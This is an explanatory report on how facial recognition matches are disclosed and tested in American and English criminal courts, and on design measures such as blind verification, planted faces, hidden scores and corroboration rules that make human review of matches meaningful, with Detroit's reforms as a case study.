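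## What happens to an automated match in court?

Prosecutors rarely offer a face match as proof of identity. If the man who robbed the shop went on trial, the shop assistant might point him out, or an officer who had once arrested him might testify that she recognised him on the footage. The jury could hear both without learning that software first suggested his name. Police treat the match as a lead, so prosecutors do not need to prove that it is reliable. Lazzaro reports in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (2025) that American defendants often do not know that software identified them.

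In *Attorney General's Reference (No. 2 of 2002)*, the Court of Appeal listed several ways to prove in an English court that a picture shows the defendant. Jurors may compare a clear picture with the defendant themselves. A witness who knows him may recognise him, an officer who has studied the footage at length may compare it with his photograph, and an expert in face comparison may give an opinion. All of these depend on resemblance, and none requires the prosecution to mention a facial recognition search. If software picked the defendant out because he looks like the offender, the evidence of someone who knows him well is weakened least, because people are much better at recognising familiar faces.

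A jury can be badly misled if it doesn't know that software searched for the suspect. Suppose the other evidence makes it 20% likely that the defendant is the robber, and the assistant, who would always pick the real robber, picks the defendant from a lineup. If police put him there because of a tip, she might pick an innocent man one time in ten, and her choice would raise the probability to about 71%. If software put him there because he looks like the robber, she might pick an innocent man half the time, and her choice would raise the probability to only 33%.

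The defence may still want to keep the match from the jury, since jurors could take it as further proof of guilt. But a lawyer can make that choice only if she knows about the search.

In the Cleveland murder case against Qeyeon Tolbert, a regional intelligence centre searched Clearview with pictures from a shop camera and sent police the results. A notice in its report limited them to internal use and barred their use in "any court filing", according to the appeals court's opinion. Tolbert asked for a hearing on whether the technology was scientifically reliable, but the trial judge did not hold one because prosecutors said they would not use the match at trial. No court had examined the reliability of the search, which had given detectives a name and helped them obtain a warrant for the apartment where they found a gun.

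Asking the police directly may not help either. In Devon & Cornwall Police's *Freedom of Information (FOI) Act request* (2025), the force reported that none of its investigations had used face recognition, then added that all forces use retrospective searching because it is built into the national database. The force may have thought the question was about live cameras, but its answer would not help a defendant find out whether police had searched for his face.

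### What American prosecutors must disclose

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must give the defence evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment. This includes evidence that undermines a prosecution witness. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

A defendant may be unable to show that a face search was material without seeing its results. Police identified Willie Lynch through a face search after an undercover drug purchase. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), he argued that prosecutors should have given him the photographs of the other candidates. A Florida appeals court rejected the claim because he could not show that the other people resembled him, even though he did not have their photographs.

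New Jersey's court rules give defendants broader rights, entitling them to relevant material in the prosecution's file. The leading case there began with the armed robbery of a mobile phone shop in 2019. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024) describes how software matched Francisco Arteaga's mugshot with grainy footage of the robber. A state centre first searched for the robber and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to New York's police, where an officer chose a different still and returned Arteaga as a possible match. Police had little other evidence, and Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey.

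In *State v. Arteaga*, the defendant asked for 13 items about the facial recognition search, and a trial judge refused. The appeals court reversed that decision (Mawla, 2023). According to Smith Forensic (2023), a forensic science blog, the court relied on the technology's novelty, the "human agency" involved in producing the images, and the fact that no New Jersey court had found the technology reliable. Arteaga also needed the material to contest two eyewitness identifications (Bloomberg Law, *Suspect Nabbed by Facial Recognition Wins Right to Inspect Tech*).

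The judges' point about human agency matters for verification because the person who chooses and edits the probe can change which faces the software returns. But a right to this information may be of little help to a jailed defendant who has to decide whether to plead guilty before he receives it.

### State v. Miles

New Jersey's Supreme Court considered an automated match in a murder case, *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026). Ahmad McPherson was shot in Jersey City in June 2021, and no camera recorded the shooting. Police showed street footage to an informant who had not seen the crime. He recognised one man as "Fat Daddy" and gave them the man's Instagram name. An officer searched a police database with the profile picture from that account, and the software returned Miles among other candidates. The informant later identified Miles's mugshot as Fat Daddy.

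Miles's sister and former girlfriend then recognised him in pictures taken about 90 minutes before the shooting. They knew him well, so this is fairly strong evidence that he was in the area, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

The trial judge ordered prosecutors to produce the same 13 items as in Arteaga's case. In June 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld most of that order but rejected a fixed checklist. Prosecutors must identify the software, the database and the operator, and explain how police used them. The court said that this basic information would be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. It said the defence could use the material to challenge the witnesses who identified Miles, criticise the investigation, and argue that somebody else committed the crime.

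The court did not order prosecutors to hand over source code or other proprietary information. A party that wants to protect such information must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a "particularized need" for it. The judge considers factors including whether an expert supports the request and whether a protective order could keep the information confidential. Arteaga had an expert's declaration, while Miles's lawyer told the court he did not know whether the code would help.

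### Other rulings

Internet Cases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case* reports that a judge dismissed the charges in *People v. Zuhdi A.* in June 2025 under the state's speedy trial law, partly because prosecutors had not adequately pursued and disclosed police and fire department records. The investigation had involved unauthorised face recognition and improper access to driving licence data. New York prosecutors generally cannot declare themselves ready for trial until they have met their disclosure duties, so a delay in finding records can use up the time the law allows. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which had represented the defendant, sued the fire department for withholding records of its face searches. It said the department had used Clearview at a protest, and accused the city of circumventing its surveillance laws.

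In Washington, D.C., police searched Clearview with footage of a shooting in June 2026, then searched their mugshot database with the image Clearview returned. The second search returned Marquis Foster, and the victim picked him from a photo lineup. Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest* reports that Foster's lawyer told the court she had never heard of this procedure, and that the judge ordered prosecutors to explain it. If Clearview returned the wrong person, the mugshot search would have looked for people who resembled that person.

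Tolbert's case in Ohio is also unfinished. After the appeals court sent it back, prosecutors appealed again. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed jointly with other groups that April, supports the defence.

These rulings bind few other courts. Maryland, Montana and Washington State require police to tell defendants before trial if they used face recognition, according to Reason's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Transparency for Facial Recognition Evidence* (2026), but few laws or rulings elsewhere give guidance.

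In England and Wales, the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 requires prosecutors to disclose unused material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or helping the defence. A candidate list with several plausible faces could meet that test. But prosecutors rely on the police to list the unused material, so a search that nobody recorded will probably go unnoticed.

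### What the defence needs to test a match

The table shows what a defence lawyer could learn from each kind of material and what the New Jersey Supreme Court decided about it in Miles's case.

| Material | What it could reveal | Position in Miles's case |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe | Whether the picture was good enough to search, and whether it showed the offender at all | Prosecutors must disclose it |
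| Edited versions of the probe | Whether editing changed the face, and which version produced the defendant's name | Prosecutors must disclose them |
| Candidate list in rank order | Other possible suspects, and how many ranked above the defendant | Prosecutors had disclosed part of this |
| Scores and their scale | Whether the defendant stood out from the other candidates | Prosecutors must explain the scale |
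| Software version and error rates | How often the product is wrong, and on what kind of picture | Prosecutors must disclose these, including public documents on error rates |
| Database details | How many strangers the software could have returned | Prosecutors must disclose information about the database |
| Operator's notes, name and training | Why the operator preferred the defendant, and whether there were doubts | Prosecutors must disclose these |
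| Threshold | Whether the software would have returned a full list for almost any face | Not among the 13 items |
| Searches that did not return the defendant | Evidence against the match | Not among the 13 items, except for edited copies of the probe |
| Source code | Programming errors | The defence must first show a particular need |

The threshold and the unsuccessful searches are important omissions. In Miles's case, both lists had exactly ten candidates, which suggests that the software returned a fixed number of faces however weak the resemblance. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief in the case, explained that police may set the threshold low to fill the list. In Arteaga's case, the unsuccessful first search might have been the most useful fact for the defence, although the search could have failed simply because the picture was poor.

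The lists in Miles's case also show why a lawyer needs more than the results alone. He ranked eighth on one list, while pictures of him filled the first five places on the other. Prosecutors disclosed four pages of results, which did not explain the difference. The New Jersey State Police had no record of any search in the case. The court's opinion is also inconsistent, first describing the top five on the second list as pictures of Miles and later as five other people.

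A lawyer also needs time and usually an expert to make use of this material. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites caseloads as high as 1,000 clients for some public defenders in Louisiana. At 2,000 working hours a year, that leaves two hours for each client, barely enough to read the results of one search. Disclosure is therefore likely to help most in serious cases where the defence can afford an expert.

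### The arguments against wider disclosure

Prosecutors argue that a search is irrelevant if they do not use it at trial. In the State of New Jersey's *Appellant's Brief in Support of Motion*, they said that Miles's sister, his former girlfriend and a local man had identified him without seeing any photographs from the search. They also argued that the informant's account would have led police to these people anyway. This is plausible because the informant had given police the former girlfriend's name and address, and she could have told them who Miles was.

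Independent evidence against a defendant does not make the search irrelevant, because the candidate list may still contain other possible suspects. ACLU's *State v. Miles Amicus Brief* (2025) calls the claim of irrelevance a "pretext" that denies defendants a fair process. If the other evidence is independent, disclosing the search should do little harm to the prosecution's case. New Jersey's attorney general conceded this for basic information, such as the picture police searched with and the candidates returned, but opposed wider disclosure without a strong need.

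The state's police chiefs' association, NJSACOP (2025), objected to disclosing source code and other proprietary information about a technology that it said had played a minimal role. The court largely agreed, and the defence probably loses little as a result. The accuracy of modern face recognition depends mostly on millions of numbers learned from training pictures, which even an expert cannot check by reading code. Testing the software on pictures like the probe would be more informative, but the defence would need a working copy, and vendors may object to that too.

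Prosecutors also warned that they might be unable to produce everything, particularly as the technology changes. This is a problem when another agency ran the search, as in Arteaga's case. The Supreme Court let the trial judge choose a remedy if prosecutors cannot comply. Lerer (2025) argues in *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Public Defender* that reliability depends heavily on the system and the analyst, so a trial without any information about them cannot be fair. Police also need to know which system produced a name to judge how much to trust it.

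### When the machine's output is the evidence

If prosecutors did offer a match as proof of identity, they would normally need an expert to explain it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires them to show that the expert's opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges consider the method's testing, peer review, known error rate, standards for use and acceptance among specialists. Face recognition has excellent test results on good pictures, but a judge would also have to consider its error rate on pictures like the probe, and that rate may be unknown.

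Prosecutors could try to introduce the output without an expert. Under Rule 901(b)(9), they can authenticate it by showing that the system produces an accurate result. A printout can match exactly what the software returned and still identify the wrong person, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses the criticism that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability.

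A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the requirements of Rule 702, as National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) explains. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. By December 2025, the drafting committee had tentatively decided to stress in the accompanying note that machines and human experts may differ at trial, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). One difference is that software cannot be cross-examined.

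Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has stalled. It drew more than 70 written comments, and the American Bar Association called it redundant. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June 2026 the judiciary's Standing Committee sent it back for further study. The drafters have planned a small conference for autumn 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version can take effect for more than three years.

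Rule 707 would do little about most face searches because it covers only evidence that a party offers in court. Prosecutors in a case like Tolbert's could still avoid a hearing by not offering the match as evidence.

### The English presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on a computer record to prove that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found the requirement impractical and argued that most computer errors are either easy to notice or come from somebody entering wrong data. A false face match is hard to notice because the face looks plausible, and it arises from correct data.

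The Post Office cases showed how unfair the presumption can be. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, in cases that relied on Horizon, an accounting system that showed money missing from their branches. To rebut the presumption, defendants needed evidence of faults, but the Post Office and the supplier, Fujitsu, held the technical records. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), criticising the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024.

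In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The ministry suggested leaving routine material, such as text messages, digital photographs and breathalyser readings, out of any change so that prosecutors would not have to prove the reliability of every device.

For a face search, the presumption should prove very little. Software can work as its makers intended and still return a stranger who resembles the robber, so evidence that it worked properly is not evidence that the match is right. The greater danger is that a defendant, like the postmasters, has to show that something went wrong without having the records he needs. The police hold those records, and he may not even know that they ran a search.

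### The fingerprint examiner in the witness box

After a fingerprint search, the examiner testifies to her own conclusion, so the defence can ask her what she saw, whether she knew the computer's result and how often examiners are wrong.

The New Jersey Supreme Court decided *State v. French G. Lee* (Rabner, 2026) five days after Miles's case. Police had found five prints after two burglaries at a restaurant, and a database search returned French Lee. An examiner testified that the prints were his, and nothing else linked him to the burglaries. Lee's lawyer had tried to exclude the testimony. She cited scientific reports that criticised the lack of a uniform standard for declaring a match and noted that the second examiner usually knows the first one's answer. She also quoted error rates of 1 in 306 and 1 in 18 from two studies, though these were upper limits rather than best estimates. The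 same report by presidential advisers considered fingerprint comparison a valid method, with a higher false positive rate than jurors probably expect.

The trial judge admitted the testimony without a hearing, relying partly on a century of practice. The Supreme Court held that he should have examined its reliability first. It appointed a retired judge, Carmen Messano, to hold the hearing and gave him from September 2026 to March 2027 to do so (New Jersey Supreme Court, 2026). Lee's conviction remains in place for now, but the court said it cannot stand if the evidence proves unreliable.

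Specialists can testify about faces too. In *R v Atkins* (2009), the English Court of Appeal allowed a face comparison expert to tell the jury how strongly the pictures supported an identification, although no statistics backed his scale of support. After a face search, such testimony would let the defence question the person who checked the match. But the court would need to know how often examiners wrongly accept lookalikes that software has picked from millions of faces. Testing examiners on pairs of random strangers would make that error look much rarer than it is.

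## Which designs make the human check real?

By the time a court examines a face comparison, the candidate may have spent months in jail. Several measures could make the comparison more reliable, or make mistakes easier to notice before anyone acts on them. Researchers have tested few of these measures on face searches, so much of the support for them comes from fingerprint work, eyewitness research and reasoning about how the errors arise.

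Detroit has adopted several of these measures. Its police wrongly arrested three people after face searches, including Robert Williams, whom they accused of a 2018 theft from a shop. The city settled his lawsuit in June 2024 and paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) sets out the terms, including new police directives on face recognition and lineups. The court can enforce the terms for four years, during which the department may not weaken its new protections. The city admitted no liability.

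### Refusing a poor picture

If the probe image is blurred, later checkers can see no more in it than the first operator did. In Detroit, an examiner in the police intelligence unit must describe the image's quality on a form before searching, and reject the request if the image is unsuitable. If the search goes ahead, the report to the detective must list anything that may make the result less reliable, such as poor light or a partly covered face.

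Detroit's directive has no numerical standard, so each examiner decides what counts as "unsuitable". A minimum number of pixels between the eyes would be easier to audit, but it would let through a sharp picture of a half-covered face.

Refusing a picture can also mean missing the culprit. In the worked example of the shop robbery, the picture was poor, and the software had only a 0.3 chance of returning the robber at the strict setting if he was in the gallery. If there is a 0.5 chance that he is in the gallery, an examiner who refuses the picture gives up a 15% chance of finding him. At that setting, 60% of the candidates would still be right, so a strict threshold might be a better response to a mediocre picture than refusal. For a picture as bad as the one in Christopher Gatlin's case, refusal is the only sensible answer, because no person could check the result.

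An operator can also get around the rule by editing a picture until it looks usable. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports a city watchdog's finding that New York's software includes editing tools, such as a paintbrush, that police policy does not permit. Officials said some former investigators had edited pictures extensively but that current staff do not. A 2025 city law requires the police to record changes to a picture and keep both the original and the edited version. Detroit's reports must include the original probe and any enhanced copy.

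### Describing the probe before opening the list

In linear sequential unmasking, an examiner studies the unknown item first and sees everything else in stages. It is called linear because the examiner should reason from the evidence to the suspect and not back again. Stewart and Kukucka recommend an expanded version for face searches, in which operators would see no irrelevant information. They would see relevant but potentially biasing information as late as possible and document how they used it.

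In the shop robbery, the operator would first look at only the frame and write down what it shows, perhaps a receding hairline and a dark mark on the left cheek that could be a shadow. The candidate list would open after that. If one candidate has a scar on his left cheek, the operator may still decide that the mark was a scar, but the notes would show that the operator was unsure about it before seeing the candidate.

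The procedure is aimed at the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case, where an examiner reinterpreted a blurred fingerprint to fit a clear one. It does not prevent such reasoning, but a reviewer who reads the notes can see it. It also does little to prevent a false match with a stranger who really has the same hairline and ears. Stewart and Kukucka proposed the method for face searches but did not test it.

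Writing the notes would take little staff time. If they took five minutes per search, writing them for all 291,341 British searches in the year to March 2026 would take about 24,000 hours, the work of roughly 14 full-time staff.

### Hiding the scores and shuffling the list

A score beside a face can change how similar the face looks, so the most cautious design would remove the scores and put the candidates in random order. Stewart and Kukucka also describe a milder version in which the operator records a decision, then sees the scores and may revise it, with both decisions kept on file. This way, operators don't have to ignore a score while making their first decision.

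The evidence for hiding scores is mixed. Random scores changed people's similarity ratings but not whom they picked, and genuine scores from a very accurate system helped people decide when to rely on it. Fingerprint examiners who received shuffled lists were more likely to miss the right print, so shuffling could leave some offenders unidentified.

*Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 investigators at a British agency about a planned AI tool. The investigators expected people to validate its output, but the study also found a case for showing a confidence score beside each result, and one participant wanted the tool to indicate when a result was uncertain. If the system revealed the scores only after the operator had judged the faces, the operator would work without a hint, and the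 investigator would still learn whether the chosen candidate scored far above the rest or barely above them.

How much time shuffling adds depends on how operators work now. Suppose the robber is on a list of 50. If the list is ranked, he will often be first, and an operator who stops there looks at one face. If it is shuffled, the operator would look at 25 or 26 faces on average before reaching him. If the robber is not on the list, as the Scottish figures suggest is true of most searches, the operator should look at all 50 either way. Shuffling therefore adds much work only for operators who would otherwise skip most of the list.

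Police could shorten the list of candidates instead. Stewart and Kukucka cite research in which longer lists made people less accurate. With good pictures, the software behind the British database nearly always ranked the right person first, so the lower places add little except lookalikes. The right person may rank much lower when the pictures are poor, but nobody has published figures for how much lower.

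### Keeping the criminal record out of the comparison

In an experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A robbery conviction shown beside a custody photograph can probably change an operator's judgment of a face in a similar way.

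The remedy is to divide the information between two people. The operator sees only faces, while the investigator knows the case and judges how much weight to give a criminal record. Some researchers object that background information can make decisions more accurate. Stewart and Kukucka reply that an examiner who relies on it may be right for the wrong reason.

The date of the candidate's photograph belongs in the comparison because faces age. Detroit's report must give that date, along with the number and dates of any other pictures of the same person in the database. The other pictures could be useful evidence against a match. If the database holds four recent photographs of a man and the software returned only an old one, the investigator should ask why the others scored so low.

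A small police force may have one person doing both jobs, so it would have to send its searches to another force or a central unit.

### Making "none of these" an ordinary answer

In a six-person lineup, five of the people are volunteers or stock photographs, so police know the witness is wrong if they pick one of the five. Stewart and Kukucka quote a description of candidate lists as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". Everybody on such a list is a possible suspect, and police can pursue whichever face the operator picks.

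Letting operators reject every candidate does not seem to be enough. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, only 25% of participants gave the correct answer, "none of them", when the screen showed scores, and 44% when it showed biographies. Stewart and Kukucka suggest borrowing two practices from eyewitness research: reminding operators that the offender may not be on the list and showing the faces one at a time. The second may not carry over to facial recognition, because viewing the faces one at a time gave no clear advantage over a grid in the Italian experiment by Naser and colleagues.

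Police could do more by making rejection the normal result. In Scotland, about one search in 67 ends in a match. If operators knew a figure like this, they would be less likely to see an empty result as a failure. Detroit's weekly statistics count searches that produced no lead separately, and managers can use such a count to notice an operator who nearly always finds a match. But some operators would become too strict and reject actual offenders.

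### A second examiner who does not know the first answer

In blind verification, a second examiner compares the faces without knowing what the first one decided. Let *h* be the chance that an examiner accepts a true match, *f* the chance that the same examiner accepts a stranger, and *q* the chance that the second examiner simply goes along with the first. Agreement between the two then multiplies the odds that the candidate is the offender by

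(*h* / *f*) × [*q* + (1 − *q*)*h*] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*].

Howard and colleagues' volunteers accepted 70% of true matches and 19% of strangers when they saw no verdict. With those rates, and a candidate who starts with a 4% chance of being the offender, the second opinion is worth this much:

| Second examiner copies the first | Odds multiplied by | 4% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 13.6 | 36% |
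| Half the time | 5.3 | 18% |
| Always | 3.7 | 13% |

An examiner who always copies the first opinion adds nothing to it. The formula also assumes that the two examiners make unrelated mistakes. That is too optimistic when the candidate is a close lookalike, so even a blind check is worth less than the first row suggests.

A second examiner who receives only pairs that a colleague has accepted can infer the colleague's answer. To conceal it, the first examiner could send the whole list, or mix each accepted pair with several rejected ones. If British police confirm about 4,300 matches a year and add three rejected pairs to each, the second examiners would make about 17,000 comparisons a year, which is very little work for the whole country.

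Detroit requires a second examiner and a supervisor to agree before a detective receives a lead, and all three must sign. The directive does not require the second examiner to work blind. The signatures were not new. The department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that its policy, written after Williams's arrest, already included "three independent sign offs". Police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, after that policy took effect.

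New York police policy also requires both checks, but police records contain no supervisory review for about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches in 2024 and 2025. The watchdog thought the written requirements were ambiguous. Authorised units had also failed to document peer reviews, so nobody can easily check whether they took place.

### Planting faces that cannot be right

An operator who has seen hundreds of correct results may stop looking carefully, and real cases rarely reveal this. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who cannot have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who died before it. An operator who picks one has certainly made a mistake.

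Planted faces would also let a police force estimate mistakes it cannot otherwise detect. Suppose 10 of the 50 faces on each list are plants, they resemble the probe as much as the other 40 do, and operators pick a plant in 1% of searches. The operators are then probably picking one of the other innocent faces in about 4% of searches. No British or American force has published such an estimate.

The test would need many trials to measure one person's accuracy. By the usual rule of thumb, an operator who makes no mistakes in 60 tests could still have an error rate of up to 5%, and it would take 300 tests without a mistake to lower that limit to 1%. A busy operator could complete that many in a year or two, but a detective who searches once a month never would. This is a reason to leave the comparisons to a few specialists.

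Planted cases would also give operators feedback. Stewart and Kukucka point out that experience does not improve accuracy without it. But operators would soon recognise old photographs of dead people, relatives might object to their use, and the software would have to stop a planted name from reaching a detective. Stewart and Kukucka note that researchers have proposed the idea in other forensic fields too, but their article reports no trial of it with face searches.

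### Written reasons, logs and audits

Without records, nobody can find out whether anyone followed the other measures, though records do not make a comparison more accurate. Detroit's detectives must attach the lead report to any request for a warrant against the person it names, and must give it to the prosecutor if charges follow. This rule would have helped in a case like Alain Vizcay Osorio's, where the detective did not tell the judge that software had supplied the name.

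Before an arrest, a Detroit detective also needs written approval from two commanding officers, who see a form listing the other evidence. Breaking the rules is major misconduct, and the penalty is dismissal. The department must keep its audit trail for at least a year, but a wrongly accused person may need longer than that to find a lawyer and sue.

The settlement also required the department to review every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a lead, and to notify the prosecutor of any arrests made without independent evidence. The department told BridgeDetroit, a local news site, that it had finished the audit but could not immediately provide a summary. The results would be the best available evidence on how often an American police force arrested people on a match and a lineup alone.

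Approval can become a formality. New York police logged 98 approved requests for face searches by federal border officials between October 2023 and October 2025, and no refusals. All the requests may have deserved approval, but the records contained little explanation of why they were approved.

### What counts as corroboration

James White, then Detroit's police chief, said in 2023 that officers need evidence from outside the technology that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime. This is a useful start, but it adds little if being in the city counts as opportunity. A gallery of local arrest photographs consists mostly of people who live nearby, so an innocent candidate from it will usually have been in the city too.

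A better test is to ask how often an innocent lookalike would produce the same evidence.

| Evidence | Would an innocent lookalike produce it? |
|---|---|
| An officer compares the two faces and agrees | Often, because the software chose him for his face |
| A second product returns the same person | Often, because it searches with the same picture |
| A stranger picks him from a lineup | Often |
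| He has the same build or haircut | Sometimes |
| A close relative recognises him in the footage | Less often, because people know familiar faces well |
| His phone was at the scene at the time | Rarely |
| Police find the stolen goods in his home | Rarely |
| His DNA is on something the offender handled | Very rarely, unless he had an innocent reason to touch it |

Detroit's form lists DNA and fingerprint hits, phone records, social media material obtained with a warrant, and witness statements. The witness category is too broad, because it covers both a shop assistant who says the robber dropped a receipt with the candidate's name on it, which is strong evidence, and one who says the candidate looks like the robber, which mostly repeats the search result. The directive still rules out an arrest based only on a match and a lineup.

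The search for corroboration must also be able to count against the candidate. A detective who looks only for evidence that fits the candidate will often find some, so the form would be better with a space for evidence that does not fit, such as an alibi or a missing tattoo.

### Why a lineup built around a match adds so little

In a photo lineup, a witness looks at the suspect's picture among at least five "fillers", pictures of people police know to be innocent.

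The usual mistake after a face search is to treat the witness's choice as independent of the match. Let *M* be the match, *L* the witness's choice of the suspect, *G* that he is guilty and *I* that he is innocent. The odds of guilt after both are

prior odds × P(*M* | *G*) / P(*M* | *I*) × P(*L* | *G*, *M*) / P(*L* | *I*, *M*).

The last term is the chance that a witness picks an innocent man whom the software selected because he looks like the culprit. That chance is much higher than it would be for an innocent man chosen at random.

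Suppose a witness always picks somebody from a lineup, and picks the real robber 70% of the time when he is in it. With five fair fillers, she would pick an ordinary innocent suspect one time in six, so her choice multiplies the odds that the suspect is the robber by 4.2 (0.7 × 6). If software chose the innocent suspect and the fillers only fit a rough description, he may be much the closest match to her memory, and she might pick him 60% of the time. Her choice then multiplies the odds by less than 1.2. If she picks a suspect who had a 4% chance of being the robber, that chance rises to 15% in the first lineup but stays below 5% in the second.

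The ACLU (2024), which represented Williams, calls this a "rigged lineup". Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, reports that Detroit police got warrants for Williams, Woodruff and a third man, Michael Oliver, using only a false match and a lineup built around it. In each case, the witness picked the software's candidate. White later acknowledged that going straight from a match to a lineup can "taint" the lineup.

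The Williams lineup was worse than the calculation suggests. According to BridgeDetroit, the witness was a shop employee who had seen the theft only on the security video. The employee was therefore comparing Williams with the same footage police had used for the search. Detroit now allows a lineup only for people who saw the offender in person.

The new lineup directive has several other rules:

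- A supervisor must confirm beforehand that reliable, independent evidence links the suspect to the crime. A match does not count.
- The lineup may not include a picture that came from the face search.
- An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the pictures one at a time.
- Officers may not tell the witness that they used face recognition.

The first rule provides most of the protection. Police could satisfy the second by using a different photograph of the same man, who would look just as much like the offender. Having an officer who cannot give hints show the pictures one at a time protects against the kind of steering that happened in Gatlin's case, but not against mistakes caused by a real resemblance.

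Police could instead fill the lineup with equally close lookalikes, so that an innocent suspect no longer stands out. Detroit's directive forbids this and specifically excludes pictures from a face search as fillers. The concern is reasonable because a witness who cannot tell the fillers from the suspect may also miss the real offender.

Requiring other evidence before a lineup helps because police must then obtain that evidence, which in this example is phone records, and once they have it they barely need the lineup. The lineup itself is no more informative, since the witness's choice multiplies the odds by less than 1.2 with or without the records.

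### What happened in Detroit

Detroit police ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025 up to 28 December, and only one produced a lead, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025). The searches concerned three murders, three robberies and three aggravated assaults. All nine probe images showed Black men, and seven came from security cameras. The department recorded no violations of its policy.

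Detroit police made 28 facial recognition searches in 2024. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* gives 136 for 2021 and 100 for 2023. The department attributes the decline to its stricter rules, and the timing partly supports this. Searches were already falling before 2024, but the steepest drop came after White announced new rules in August 2023 and the city settled with Williams the following June. Bad publicity and the threat of dismissal may also have discouraged detectives. The rule limiting searches to violent crimes and home invasions cannot explain the drop, because it dates from 2019.

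Detectives may have lost interest because a match no longer leads quickly to a lineup and a warrant. If so, the rules stopped the searches that were most likely to end in a weak arrest. Or the forms and approvals may be too much trouble, in which case police are also giving up searches that would have found offenders.

In 2020, 60% of 115 requests produced a possible match. If that rate still applied, the chance of one lead or none in nine searches would be about 0.4%, so something has probably changed. Examiners may have become more willing to reject every candidate, which would be good evidence that the check is real. But detectives may also be saving the technology for their hardest cases, with the worst pictures, and the department may not count a "possible match" and a "lead" in the same way. The weekly report covers only requests that examiners fulfilled, so it leaves out the number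 they refused.

The figures also don't show that the rules prevent wrongful arrests. The published counts for 2020, 2021 and 2023 total about 350 searches, which led to only one known wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. At that rate, nine searches would have about a 3% chance of producing another, even if nothing else had improved. The department has no figures for how many searches led to an arrest or a conviction, so nobody can measure how many of either were lost because of the decline in searches.

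### A tool that puts other evidence beside the ranking

The British National Crime Agency has tried building the means of checking into the software. Its analysts look for sexual offences by strangers that the same person may have committed. They start from one offence, the index offence, and search a database of about 37,000 cases for others with similar and unusual behaviour. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, studied a tool that ranks the cases for them.

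The tool gives each case a probability between 0 and 1 that it is linked to the index offence. Beside the probability are five coloured cells, one for each thing the model considers:

- similarity of the offender's behaviour
- distance between the crimes
- time between the crimes
- difference in time of day
- difference in the victims' ages

Darker cells contributed more to the probability, so an analyst can see whether a case ranks highly because the offender behaved similarly or only because it happened nearby. A separate window, the behavioural matrix, lists what the offender did in the index offence and marks which of those behaviours also occurred in the other case. It contains no predictions and resembles the tables analysts used to make by hand.

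Six analysts volunteered and completed 16 sessions with real crimes, usually lasting 75 minutes to two hours. They saw the top 20 cases, and the researchers tracked their eye movements and mouse clicks. The analysts looked most at the case reference number, which they needed to open the full record in another database. They stopped reading the probabilities partway down the list but kept examining behaviour and distance for lower-ranked cases.

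In 12 of the 16 sessions, the analysts opened the behavioural matrix at least ten times, almost always to compare a single case with the index offence. Woodhams and colleagues conclude that analysts used the predictions selectively and frequently checked them against other evidence. The analysts also noticed that a chart comparing the cases was showing wrong data, an unplanned error that tested their checking as a planted one would have.

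Some analysts checked far more than others. One opened the matrix 38 times in the first session, while another opened it four times in that session and only once in each of the next two, for less than 20 seconds. The second analyst may have checked the cases in other databases, which the equipment did not record. The average opening also shortened, from 2.5 minutes in the first session to 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Woodhams and colleagues attribute this to a complicated first case and growing familiarity with the tool, but growing complacency would produce the same pattern.

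The study did not measure whether the analysts reached the right answers, and no group worked without the predictions. Every list contained at least one truly linked crime, though the analysts did not know this, so the study could not test whether they would reject a list without one. The analysts were also volunteers who knew that two researchers were watching them, and people probably check more carefully when watched.

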